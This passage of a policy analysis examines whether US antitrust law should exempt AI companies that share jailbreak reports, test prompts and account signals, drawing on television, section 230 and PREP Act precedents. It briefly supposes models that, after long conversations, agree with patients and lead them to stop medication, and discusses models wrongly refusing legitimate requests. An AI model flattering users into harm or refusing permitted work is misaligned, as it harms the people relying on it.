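Congress has also exempted competitors who wanted to agree on content. The Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 (U.S. Code, *Television program improvement*) let networks, producers and trade associations jointly develop voluntary guidelines to reduce the negative impact of violence on television. The Act listed an activity, developing and distributing guidelines, and a harm, violence. It did not protect anything that resulted in a boycott, and it lasted three years from 1 December 1990.

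Congress considered a longer list of harms. The Senate's version, approved in May 1989, included an amendment by Senator Jesse Helms that would also have covered sexually explicit material and scenes glorifying drug use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First Off* (1989). The House passed a version about violence that August by 399 votes to 18, and the final law covered only violence.

The shorter list created its own dual-purpose problem. Suppose two networks met in 1991 to discuss crime dramas in which a glamorous drug dealer shoots his rivals. The exemption would have covered a guideline about how much of the shooting to show, but not one against making drug dealers glamorous, even if the networks thought the glamour made the violence more harmful.

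The guidelines continued after the exemption ended. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Will Not Challenge Extension of Voluntary Program* (1993) announced that independent stations could keep their guidelines and viewer warnings. (The announcement is dated January 1993 but almost certainly came out in January 1994, because the exemption did not end until December 1993.) In its letter to the stations' association, the department noted the association's statement that each station chose its own programmes. Voluntary guidelines may therefore have been defensible without the exemption, as most exchanges of jailbreaks probably are.

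Congress later returned to the subjects it had left out. In 2000 the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on antitrust law and industry self-regulation that covered explicit sex, violence and "other harmful material" in music, films and video games.

### The catch-all in section 230

Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Act protects online services from lawsuits when they restrict certain material in good faith. The list covers obscene, excessively violent and harassing content, among other things, and ends with a well-known catch-all for anything the service considers "otherwise objectionable". A related provision protects companies that give others the technical means to block such material.

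In *Enigma Software Group v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit considered what the phrase "otherwise objectionable" in section 230 covers. Both companies sell computer security software. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes had changed its criteria in 2016 so that it could flag Enigma's programs as potentially unwanted and take its customers. A trial judge dismissed the case under that section. The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one, holding that the phrase does not cover software that a company blocks for anticompetitive reasons. The court had to assume at that stage that Enigma's allegations were true, so it did not decide why Malwarebytes had blocked the programs. The dissenting judge thought the statute's broad wording protected Malwarebytes.

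The majority declined to limit the catch-all to material like the listed examples, because the examples have too little in common. Lewd material is not necessarily violent, and harassing material may be neither. The July 2026 bill's list is similarly mixed, with nerve agents, foreign theft of models and AI systems that nobody can shut down. If Congress added "or similar risks" to that list, a court might struggle to decide which other risks were similar.

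*Enigma* also suggests a different way to use purpose. The court excluded a bad motive without requiring the company to rank its good ones. A company that blocks a program for being both deceptive and insecure doesn't have to prove which reason mattered more. If Congress applied the same rule to jailbreak reports, the sender wouldn't need to separate its concern about weapons from its concern about fraud. It would lose the exemption only if it meant to disadvantage a competitor.

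The drawback is that a competitor can easily allege a bad motive, and checking the allegation takes time. Enigma and Malwarebytes, for example, were still in court in 2023.

### Lists that officials can change

Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act, the Secretary of Health and Human Services issues emergency declarations that each name a disease or other threat and the kinds of drugs, vaccines or devices that may be used against it. People and companies that make, distribute or administer those products are then immune from most lawsuits over injuries. The main exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

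A declaration therefore lists both harms and items, and the Secretary can amend it without going back to Congress. The department did so repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic, for example to protect pharmacists who gave additional kinds of vaccines.

Some protected products also have ordinary uses. In March 2020 Congress extended the immunity to certain respirators, including types of mask that builders wear against dust. The immunity applies only when someone uses the product against the declared threat during the period in the declaration. The Act may therefore protect the manufacturer if a mask fails and a nurse catches COVID-19, but ordinary law applies if a builder breathes in silica dust through the same model.

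This works because an injured person can usually say what the mask was for. A general repair to an AI model is harder to divide by purpose.

For cybersecurity, too, Congress is considering a list that the executive can change. In September 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously advanced a bill to renew the 2015 Act. The committee's *Committee Advances Chairman Garbarino, Rep. Ogles Bills to Preserve Critical Cybersecurity Tools* (2025) says the bill updates the Act's definitions for new tactics and targets such as AI. As introduced, the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act* (2025), would expressly include vulnerabilities in any technology, such as AI, on the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies "or successor list".

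The White House could therefore extend the definition to a new technology by updating its own list. This would make it easier to argue that a jailbreak report is a cyber threat indicator. But the company would still have to show that the jailbreak is a *security* vulnerability, and a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write a scam script might not qualify, for the reasons above.

### A two-part list for AI

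Congress could combine these approaches by listing technical items for exchanges and catastrophic harms for restrictions on products:

> Companies may exchange the following in good faith to protect AI systems against misuse or malfunction: (a) a vulnerability, with the prompts and answers needed to reproduce it; (b) test prompts, and test results for models already on the market; (c) rules, training examples, code or trained models for detecting misuse; (d) technical signs of account misuse; (e) repairs, and when they will be ready; and (f) help with using any of these. This permission does not cover a promise about what a company will block, release or charge, or whom it will serve; an exchange of prices, costs, customer lists or other competitive plans; or an exchange meant to disadvantage a competitor. An agreement to delay or limit an AI system is exempt only if its exclusive purpose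 is to reduce a covered risk and the companies notify the Justice Department before it begins.

Paragraph 1 has no threshold of harm. Its list is closed because a catch-all for "other technical information", though convenient for companies, would be the easiest place to hide a commercial agreement. The entries are general enough that most new attacks would still count as vulnerabilities.

Test results qualify only if the model is already on the market, because a competitor could usually test such a model itself. If an unreleased model proved able to design a nerve agent, the developer could still warn others under the bill's existing exemption for covered risks, which the draft would keep.

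Paragraph 3 keeps the bill's strict test for delays. Two companies could not jointly postpone a model on the grounds that it might help scammers, although each could postpone its own.

### Cases A to D under the draft

The draft treats most of the earlier cases quite differently from the July 2026 bill:

| Action | July 2026 bill | Two-part list |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: sending a jailbreak with ten weapons results and ten fraud results | Doubtful | Exempt |
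| Case B: jointly testing released models on twelve categories of harm | Fails | Exempt |
| Case C: sending a training method with chemical-weapons rules | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| Case C: the recipient later builds a scam filter | Probably loses its exemption | Keeps its exemption |
| Case D: warning about suspicious accounts before anyone notices the pathogen questions | Fails | Exempt |
| Case D: both companies promise to ban every account on the list | Probably excluded as a boycott | Not exempt |

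In Case A, the sender's lawyer would check that the email describes a vulnerability and includes the material needed to reproduce it, and would no longer have to ask why it includes ten fraud results. A file of 200 scam scripts might be more than the recipient needs to reproduce the vulnerability, but most of it could qualify as test results or training examples.

Case B changes most. The companies could exchange all 288 prompts, the unsafe answers and the scores for each category. Exchanging scores could still weaken competition over safeguards. Congress could leave scores out of the list, but a recipient could easily work them out from the prompts and unsafe answers. If a company reports 9 unsafe answers to 24 fraud prompts, its competitor can calculate a failure rate of 37.5%. Congress could instead require companies to publish their scores, though some weapons scores might be too dangerous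 to release.

Case D shows why speed matters. An analyst could send the proxies and email pattern on Monday, when the accounts only looked suspicious, and the companies could run a nightly feed. But some of the 40 accounts might belong to a reseller's innocent customers, so Congress should add the 2015 Act's rule on removing unrelated personal information. That rule could let a company send an email address that someone used to open a fraudulent account, but not that person's harmless conversations.

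The draft would not settle every bad-faith claim. Suppose Company A adds a small competitor's shopping agent to its feed of abusive accounts, and Company B blocks the agent. The exemption should cover A's warning if A really thought the agent was scraping private data, but not if A wanted the agent's customers for itself. A court would have to examine A's motive, as in *Enigma*, and that could take years. But the question would arise only when somebody had a plausible reason to suspect A, not every time a report mentioned fraud.

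### A harm nobody foresaw

Suppose several companies discover in 2028 that their models sometimes lead patients to stop taking prescribed medicine. This happens only after several hundred messages, when the model begins to agree with whatever the patient already believes. Nobody is attacking the models, and no individual answer breaks a rule.

The July 2026 bill would probably not cover an exchange about this problem. The model isn't helping to build a weapon or damaging infrastructure, and the companies can still shut it down. A catch-all for similar risks would be little help, since the problem doesn't closely resemble anything on the list.

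Paragraph 1 would let the companies immediately share the conversations that reproduce the problem, their test prompts and any repair that works. They would first have to remove patients' names and other identifying details. The draft covers malfunction as well as misuse, so the companies could share this material even though no attacker was involved.

The companies could not jointly agree to withdraw the feature that allows long conversations. This would be a serious gap if thousands of patients were dying and each company feared losing customers by acting alone. Congress could let the Attorney General fill it by adding a risk to the list used in paragraph 3. The PREP Act is a useful model because its declarations name a specific threat and a time period, though the Attorney General's additions should probably expire after about 180 days unless Congress renews them.

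Letting an agency update the lists also creates problems. The PREP Act bars courts from reviewing the Secretary's declarations, and a similar bar would be hard to justify for an antitrust exemption. Companies would have a strong incentive to lobby the agency to list a new risk just before a competitor's launch. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons and allowing court review would reduce that danger but slow the process. Officials might also be slow to act, as the antitrust agencies were with guidance on AI security.

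For technical items, the companies wouldn't need the agency at all, so a slow official would delay only agreements to restrict products.

### A content policy presented as a technical item

A list of covered harms and activities gives companies a reason to describe a commercial agreement as something on the list. Suppose two companies write a document called "Shared Classifier Rules", with 20 rules about weapons and 280 about adult fiction, political satire, legal advice and medical questions. Both companies train classifiers on the rules and start using them on the same day. A customer who used to buy a model for writing adult fiction from one company can no longer buy one from either.

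Rules for detecting misuse are on the list, so the companies would say that paragraph 1 covers the document. They may be right about the exchange itself. But if they promised each other to use the rules, paragraph 2 would leave that promise without an exemption, and paragraph 3 would not provide one because adult fiction is not a covered risk. A court would then judge the promise under ordinary antitrust law.

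The companies might avoid writing the promise down. A customer could still point out that they adopted 300 identical rules on the same day, and that each would probably have lost business if it had been the only one to refuse adult fiction. Courts can infer an agreement from such evidence. The exemption shouldn't prevent the customer from using the exchange as evidence, and Congress could say so expressly.

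The companies could also argue that adult fiction is "misuse" because their own terms of service forbid it. The draft doesn't define the word, so this argument might succeed. Congress could define misuse as conduct that is unlawful or creates a real risk of injury, financial loss or unauthorised access. Fraud, stalking and self-harm advice would then qualify, while satire and most adult fiction would not. This would bring back a list of harms, but a much broader one. A company would only have to show that a rule addressed a harm on the list, not that the rule's exclusive purpose was to stop a catastrophe.

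The television exemption is a better model for companies that want common rules on lawful content. They could ask Congress for a separate exemption that names lawful content as its subject, keeps the guidelines voluntary and ends after a few years. The public could then see that competitors were agreeing on what their products would refuse, which might be hard to tell from a document about classifiers.

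## Should the exemption extend to ordinary harms?

Congress has a good case for protecting exchanges of technical information about any kind of harm, but a much weaker case for protecting common rules about what models refuse. The best arguments for a narrow exemption concern agreements that limit products, and most of the officials and experts who oppose an exemption were responding to calls for a coordinated slowdown. But the evidence that antitrust law stops companies from sharing jailbreaks is weaker than supporters of an exemption suggest.

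### The case for a narrow exemption

Someone who wants to limit the exemption to catastrophic harms can argue as follows:

1. The more an exemption covers, the more abuse it invites.
2. AI companies compete over what their models refuse, so common rules on ordinary content would give customers less choice.
3. Companies can already lawfully exchange most technical information about ordinary harms.
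4. Extending the exemption to those harms would therefore add a real risk for little benefit.

The worry about abuse has some historical basis. One of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Some people who want more legal protection for safety work share the concern. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that legal doubt discourages useful cooperation, but opposes a general exemption for AI companies because the industry is so concentrated.

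A broader exemption would also give competitors more reasons to meet. If it covers only catastrophic harms, two companies might talk a few times a year, when a model seems able to help with a weapon. If it also covers fraud, harassment, self-harm and bad medical advice, they could have a legitimate reason to talk every week about almost any feature of a chatbot. They could mention prices or release dates at any of these meetings, and a court would find it harder to tell a real safety meeting from a pretext.

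But the risk of abuse depends at least as much on what the companies may do as on which harms they may discuss. A short list of harms is a good safeguard when companies agree to delay products, since delays keep those products from customers. It is less useful when companies exchange information, because Congress can limit abuse there by excluding prices and business plans.

### Competition over what models refuse

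Refusals affect what customers get for their money. Suppose a publisher sends 100,000 legitimate requests a month to a model that wrongly refuses 2% of them, and a competitor's model would refuse 5%. The first model answers 3,000 more of the publisher's requests each month. If the two companies agreed to refuse the same 5%, the publisher would lose those answers and couldn't get them by switching to the competitor.

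Companies treat refusals as a commercial matter. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched its Grok chatbot in 2023, it promised that Grok would answer questions most other AI systems rejected. Anthropic reduced false refusals by its weapons classifiers because the first version was too strict to sell. Some customers want more refusals, such as a school that doesn't want its pupils to read violent stories. It is unclear how many customers choose a model by what it refuses, but a common rule would take that choice away from all of them.

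Agreements between developers usually reduce customers' choice more when they cover ordinary harms than when they cover catastrophic ones. Suppose the three largest developers agree that their models will never write a phishing email, which is a message that tricks people into giving away passwords. This would stop some scammers, but it would also stop a bank that sends its own staff fake phishing emails to train them to spot real ones. The bank could no longer switch to a developer that allows such requests after checking who its customers are. By contrast, a common rule against explaining how to disperse a nerve agent would inconvenience hardly anyone.

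Supporters of common rules can reply that this kind of competition sometimes hurts people. A company that makes its chatbot stricter about self-harm may lose users to a laxer competitor, so each waits for the others. That may well be true, although the 1978 engineers' decision prevents the companies from using it as a defence in court. But Congress could set a minimum rule itself, after hearing from patients, doctors and small developers as well as the largest companies, instead of letting rivals settle the matter in private. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance for a similar reason, arguing that the major developers' incentives don't lead them to keep AI safe.

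The argument about choice supports leaving promises about refusals out of the exemption, as the two-part draft list would, but it gives little reason to leave out reports of flaws in a model, such as jailbreaks. A company that learns of a trick for getting adult fiction out of its model can still choose to block the trick, ignore it or start advertising that it allows adult fiction.

### If the exchange is already lawful

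Opponents of a wider exemption can point to lawyers who think existing law is enough. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. This is probably right for an exchange of technical facts about a fraud jailbreak.

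But it also weakens the objection to an exemption. If swapping fraud jailbreaks is already lawful, exempting it would legalise very little, and customers would lose few claims they could have won. They would mainly lose the chance to find out through a lawsuit whether an exchange was a cover for something worse. They would keep part of that chance if, as under the July 2026 bill, the company had to prove that it qualified for the exemption.

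So widening the exemption for technical exchanges would have a fairly small downside, and the main benefit would be speed and certainty. The size of that benefit depends on how much legal doubt holds companies back.

### The case for covering dual-purpose work

The argument for a wider exemption has three premises of its own:

1. Many safeguards reduce catastrophic and ordinary harms together, and companies can't cleanly separate the two.
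2. Legal doubt deters companies even from exchanges that are lawful.
3. A narrow exemption may lead companies to withhold general fixes, or to describe ordinary content rules as work on catastrophic risks.
4. Congress should therefore protect dual-purpose work as a whole.

Work on safeguards against catastrophic harms can't be separated from work on ordinary harms when it deals with general jailbreaks or repairs to a model's refusal training, but it can be when it deals with a classifier trained only on chemical weapons.

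Account signals are also hard to divide by purpose, even when companies want them for stopping distillation, the purpose the sponsors favour most. According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has identified information that companies could usefully share to stop distillation, including account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed prompts". These are short codes that let two companies check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Companies use much the same information to find scammers. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) treated this overlap as an advantage and recommended that efforts against distillation focus on measures that also counter other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse.

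Defenders of a narrow exemption can answer that Congress only needs to protect incidental benefits, for instance with a clause that lets a weapons repair keep its exemption even if it also stops scams. Such a clause would cover most general repairs, but not the early warning in Case D, which the company sent before anyone had noticed a weapons risk.

Even a small legal risk can deter an exchange that nobody thinks is illegal, because the company sending a report takes on legal risk to help a competitor. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's lawyers think each report it sends has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a lawsuit that would cost $10 million to defend and win. The expected cost is $5,000 per report. The company would be paying that to fix a competitor's model, so it may not send the report, even though its lawyers expect to win. This calculation leaves out the benefit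 to the sender if its competitors warn it in return.

### Evidence that antitrust doubt deters sharing

The most specific evidence is the sworn testimony of Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, about its members' caution over distillation. The transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Meserole raised antitrust himself when a congressman asked what leverage China would gain if its models spread around the world.

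Meserole did not tell the committee that members were withholding information about jailbreaks. The members' caution about distillation is only weak evidence that they are equally cautious about jailbreaks, because fighting distillation may require more than sharing facts. To keep a Chinese developer from copying American models, several companies might have to refuse the same customers or limit access to new models at the same time, which looks much more like a boycott or a restriction on output than sharing facts does.

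In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), Meserole asks for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and adds that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He declines to advocate particular policies, so the statement is not an argument for the bill. His organisation depends on the six companies it represents, and they would benefit from more legal protection, but he would know about the meetings he describes.

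The Just Security article's broader claim about deterrence relies partly on off-the-record remarks that outsiders can't check. The article also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious company lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation" between ordinary employees. Some cooperation has happened since. The article's authors also have an intellectual stake in the claim because they were involved in the bill.

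The companies disagree. In 2023, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law permits, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute notes in its comments. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. He asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

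Three days later, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, took the opposite view. He said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports. He said the companies had been working together for several weeks, and compared this to airlines helping each other with safety.

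Lehane's statement is good evidence that legal doubt doesn't stop a large, determined company, but it is weaker evidence about what the law allows. OpenAI was already working with its competitors, so saying that it needed a waiver would have suggested that it was breaking the law.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September shows why companies might choose such words carefully. Four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, and are seeking treble damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the antitrust risk, and the companies' decision to go ahead anyway as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the companies'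 safety concerns are fake.

The lawsuit makes the fear of private plaintiffs more credible. It also makes the companies' later statements less useful as evidence, because a company that says it needs an exemption may be helping the people suing it. But the plaintiffs are suing over an alleged slowdown, not over one company warning another about a jailbreak.

The best evidence that antitrust law has not widely deterred safety cooperation is what companies have already shared. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and whole repositories of jailbreaks. They have also used their agreement to develop test data and guidance for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could be used for good or harm.

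Doubt about antitrust law may still have led the members to share fewer jailbreaks, or to share them later. This doubt may matter more to companies outside the group. SpaceXAI and the smaller developers were not members when the Just Security article appeared, and a startup with one lawyer can't easily set up its own channel that complies with antitrust law. The Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier companies, which would help show whether the arrangement can extend to more companies.

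The members could settle much of this by publishing how many reports their lawyers delayed in a year, for how long, and how often they removed material about ordinary harms. Congress would learn far more from those figures than from off-the-record remarks. The evidence so far suggests that uncertainty about antitrust law is a serious obstacle to joint action against distillation, and probably a smaller one to exchanging jailbreaks.

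### How companies might react to a narrow exemption

Supporters of a wider exemption also fear that a narrow one would make behaviour worse. This is a prediction about how lawyers would read such an exemption, since no such law exists for AI yet.

A narrow exemption could make companies share less about ordinary harms than they do now. Today, no category of jailbreak report is protected, so a lawyer reviewing one just asks whether sharing it is likely to harm competition. Once Congress protects reports about weapons, that lawyer may start to treat sharing anything else as risky. The easiest advice for the lawyer to give would be to remove the fraud results, as in Case A.

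The lawyer might instead use the time saved on the clearly protected weapons results to review the fraud results, and approve those too. Congress could make this more likely by stating in the law that an exchange isn't suspicious merely because the exemption doesn't cover it. Opponents of a broad exemption would lose nothing, since this statement wouldn't protect any conduct that is illegal now.

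The risk that companies will relabel ordinary harms as catastrophic ones is a poor reason to extend the exemption. Suppose two companies want a common rule against answering questions about prescription drugs, because wrong answers embarrass them. They might call it a rule about chemical weapons to fit a narrow exemption. If the exemption covered all harms to users, they wouldn't need to disguise the rule and their records would be more accurate, but patients would have just as little choice. It would be better to exclude agreements about what models refuse, whichever harm the companies name.

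### What the critics and supporters were discussing

Many objections to an antitrust exemption don't apply to jailbreak reports, because the people who made them were discussing something else.

Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made the best-known objection on 15 September, a few days after Amodei's essay. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic directly. He argued that AI companies want regulations that would keep new competitors out, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when they also ask for an antitrust exemption. His reasoning applies most strongly to a slowdown, because established companies could lose little by pausing together if new rules also kept startups from overtaking them.

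Part of Ferguson's worry does apply to exchanges of information. If only the largest developers can join a group that shares jailbreaks, their models may become safer than a startup's without being better engineered. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring any group that uses the exemption to admit every developer that can keep the information secure. More members would increase the risk of a leak, so the group might still need to restrict access to its most dangerous weapons results.

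The Trump administration's "moat-digging" complaint also concerned a different request. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In April the administration had promised to help private companies coordinate against distillation, so it doesn't oppose all cooperation between AI developers. That promise, however, concerned a foreign threat and not everyday fraud.

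Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Their subject, as the title suggests, is the pace of development, so a reader persuaded by them could still support an exemption limited to technical warnings.

The Chamber of Commerce's experts were also answering a question about coordinated releases, and some of their reasons for opposing an exemption apply to sharing safeguards more than others. The objection to weighing safety against lost competition has little force when nobody has agreed to compete less. The general objection to special exceptions applies to any exemption. One expert who held this view conceded that the lack of an exemption might discourage cooperation that helps competition, and suggested using a standard-setting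 organisation instead.

The table sets out what each person or group was discussing:

| Who | Position | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Just Security | Supports the July 2026 bill | Exchanges and agreed delays, for covered risks only |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Wants a safe harbour in agency guidance | Joint work on safety and cybersecurity |
| Meserole | Wants clear guidance | Information-sharing, especially about distillation |
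| Miller | Sees more room under existing law | Joint safety work |
| OpenAI | Sees no need for a waiver | Coordination on safety in general |
| Felstead | Wants a narrow mechanism with conditions | Coordinated pauses |
| Ferguson | Is suspicious of an exemption | Responded to calls for a slower pace |
| Trump administration | Opposes a broad exemption | Coordinated slowdown |
| Hanley and Rao | Call the request a ruse | Pace of development |
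| Most of the Chamber's experts | Oppose an exemption, though many welcome guidance | Slowing or coordinating releases |

Most people who discussed information-sharing favour some form of legal clarity, but not necessarily for ordinary harms. The bill's supporters defend a list of catastrophic risks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute comes closest to supporting a wider scope, because it wants the safe harbour to include hallucinations and model drift, a gradual change in how a model behaves. It points out that safety and security can overlap, for example when a jailbreak leads to unsafe hallucinations.

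### Agency guidance as an alternative

Guidance could cover ordinary harms with less risk than an exemption, because customers and others could still sue a company that abused it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could say that they don't expect to challenge exchanges of jailbreaks, test prompts or account signals, whatever the harm, as long as the companies leave out prices and plans.

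The agencies could update their 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information without waiting for Congress or settling the debate over a slowdown. They left the statement in force when they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in 2024. The Competitive Enterprise Institute says that the statement focuses on technical details such as internet addresses and the signatures of known threats, and doesn't adequately cover jailbreaks.

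Guidance is also easier to correct than legislation. One of the Chamber's experts preferred it because new technology might soon make Congress's rules obsolete, while agencies can amend or withdraw guidance that no longer works. That flexibility is partly a drawback for companies. Sharing a single jailbreak report is finished in a day, so later changes to the guidance hardly matter. A company that spends two years building a shared system for account signals would worry more that a new administration might withdraw the guidance, as the agencies did with the old guidelines.

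Guidance would work only if the agencies acted quickly, and some of its supporters doubt they would. One expert asked for "prompt (!)" answers to companies' requests for advice. Another thought a business review letter would suit the problem well but had little confidence in today's agencies.

Guidance would also leave companies open to private lawsuits like the one filed in September. A similar claim about information-sharing would probably fail, but the companies would still have to pay to defend against it.

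The antitrust agencies could still issue guidance before Congress acts, as they did in 2014, about 20 months before the cybersecurity law passed. If companies then shared many more warnings about fraud and other ordinary harms, fear of the agencies had probably been holding them back, and Congress would have less reason to widen the exemption. If sharing barely changed, companies might still fear private lawsuits, which an exemption could address, or they might not want to help their competitors, which an exemption wouldn't change.
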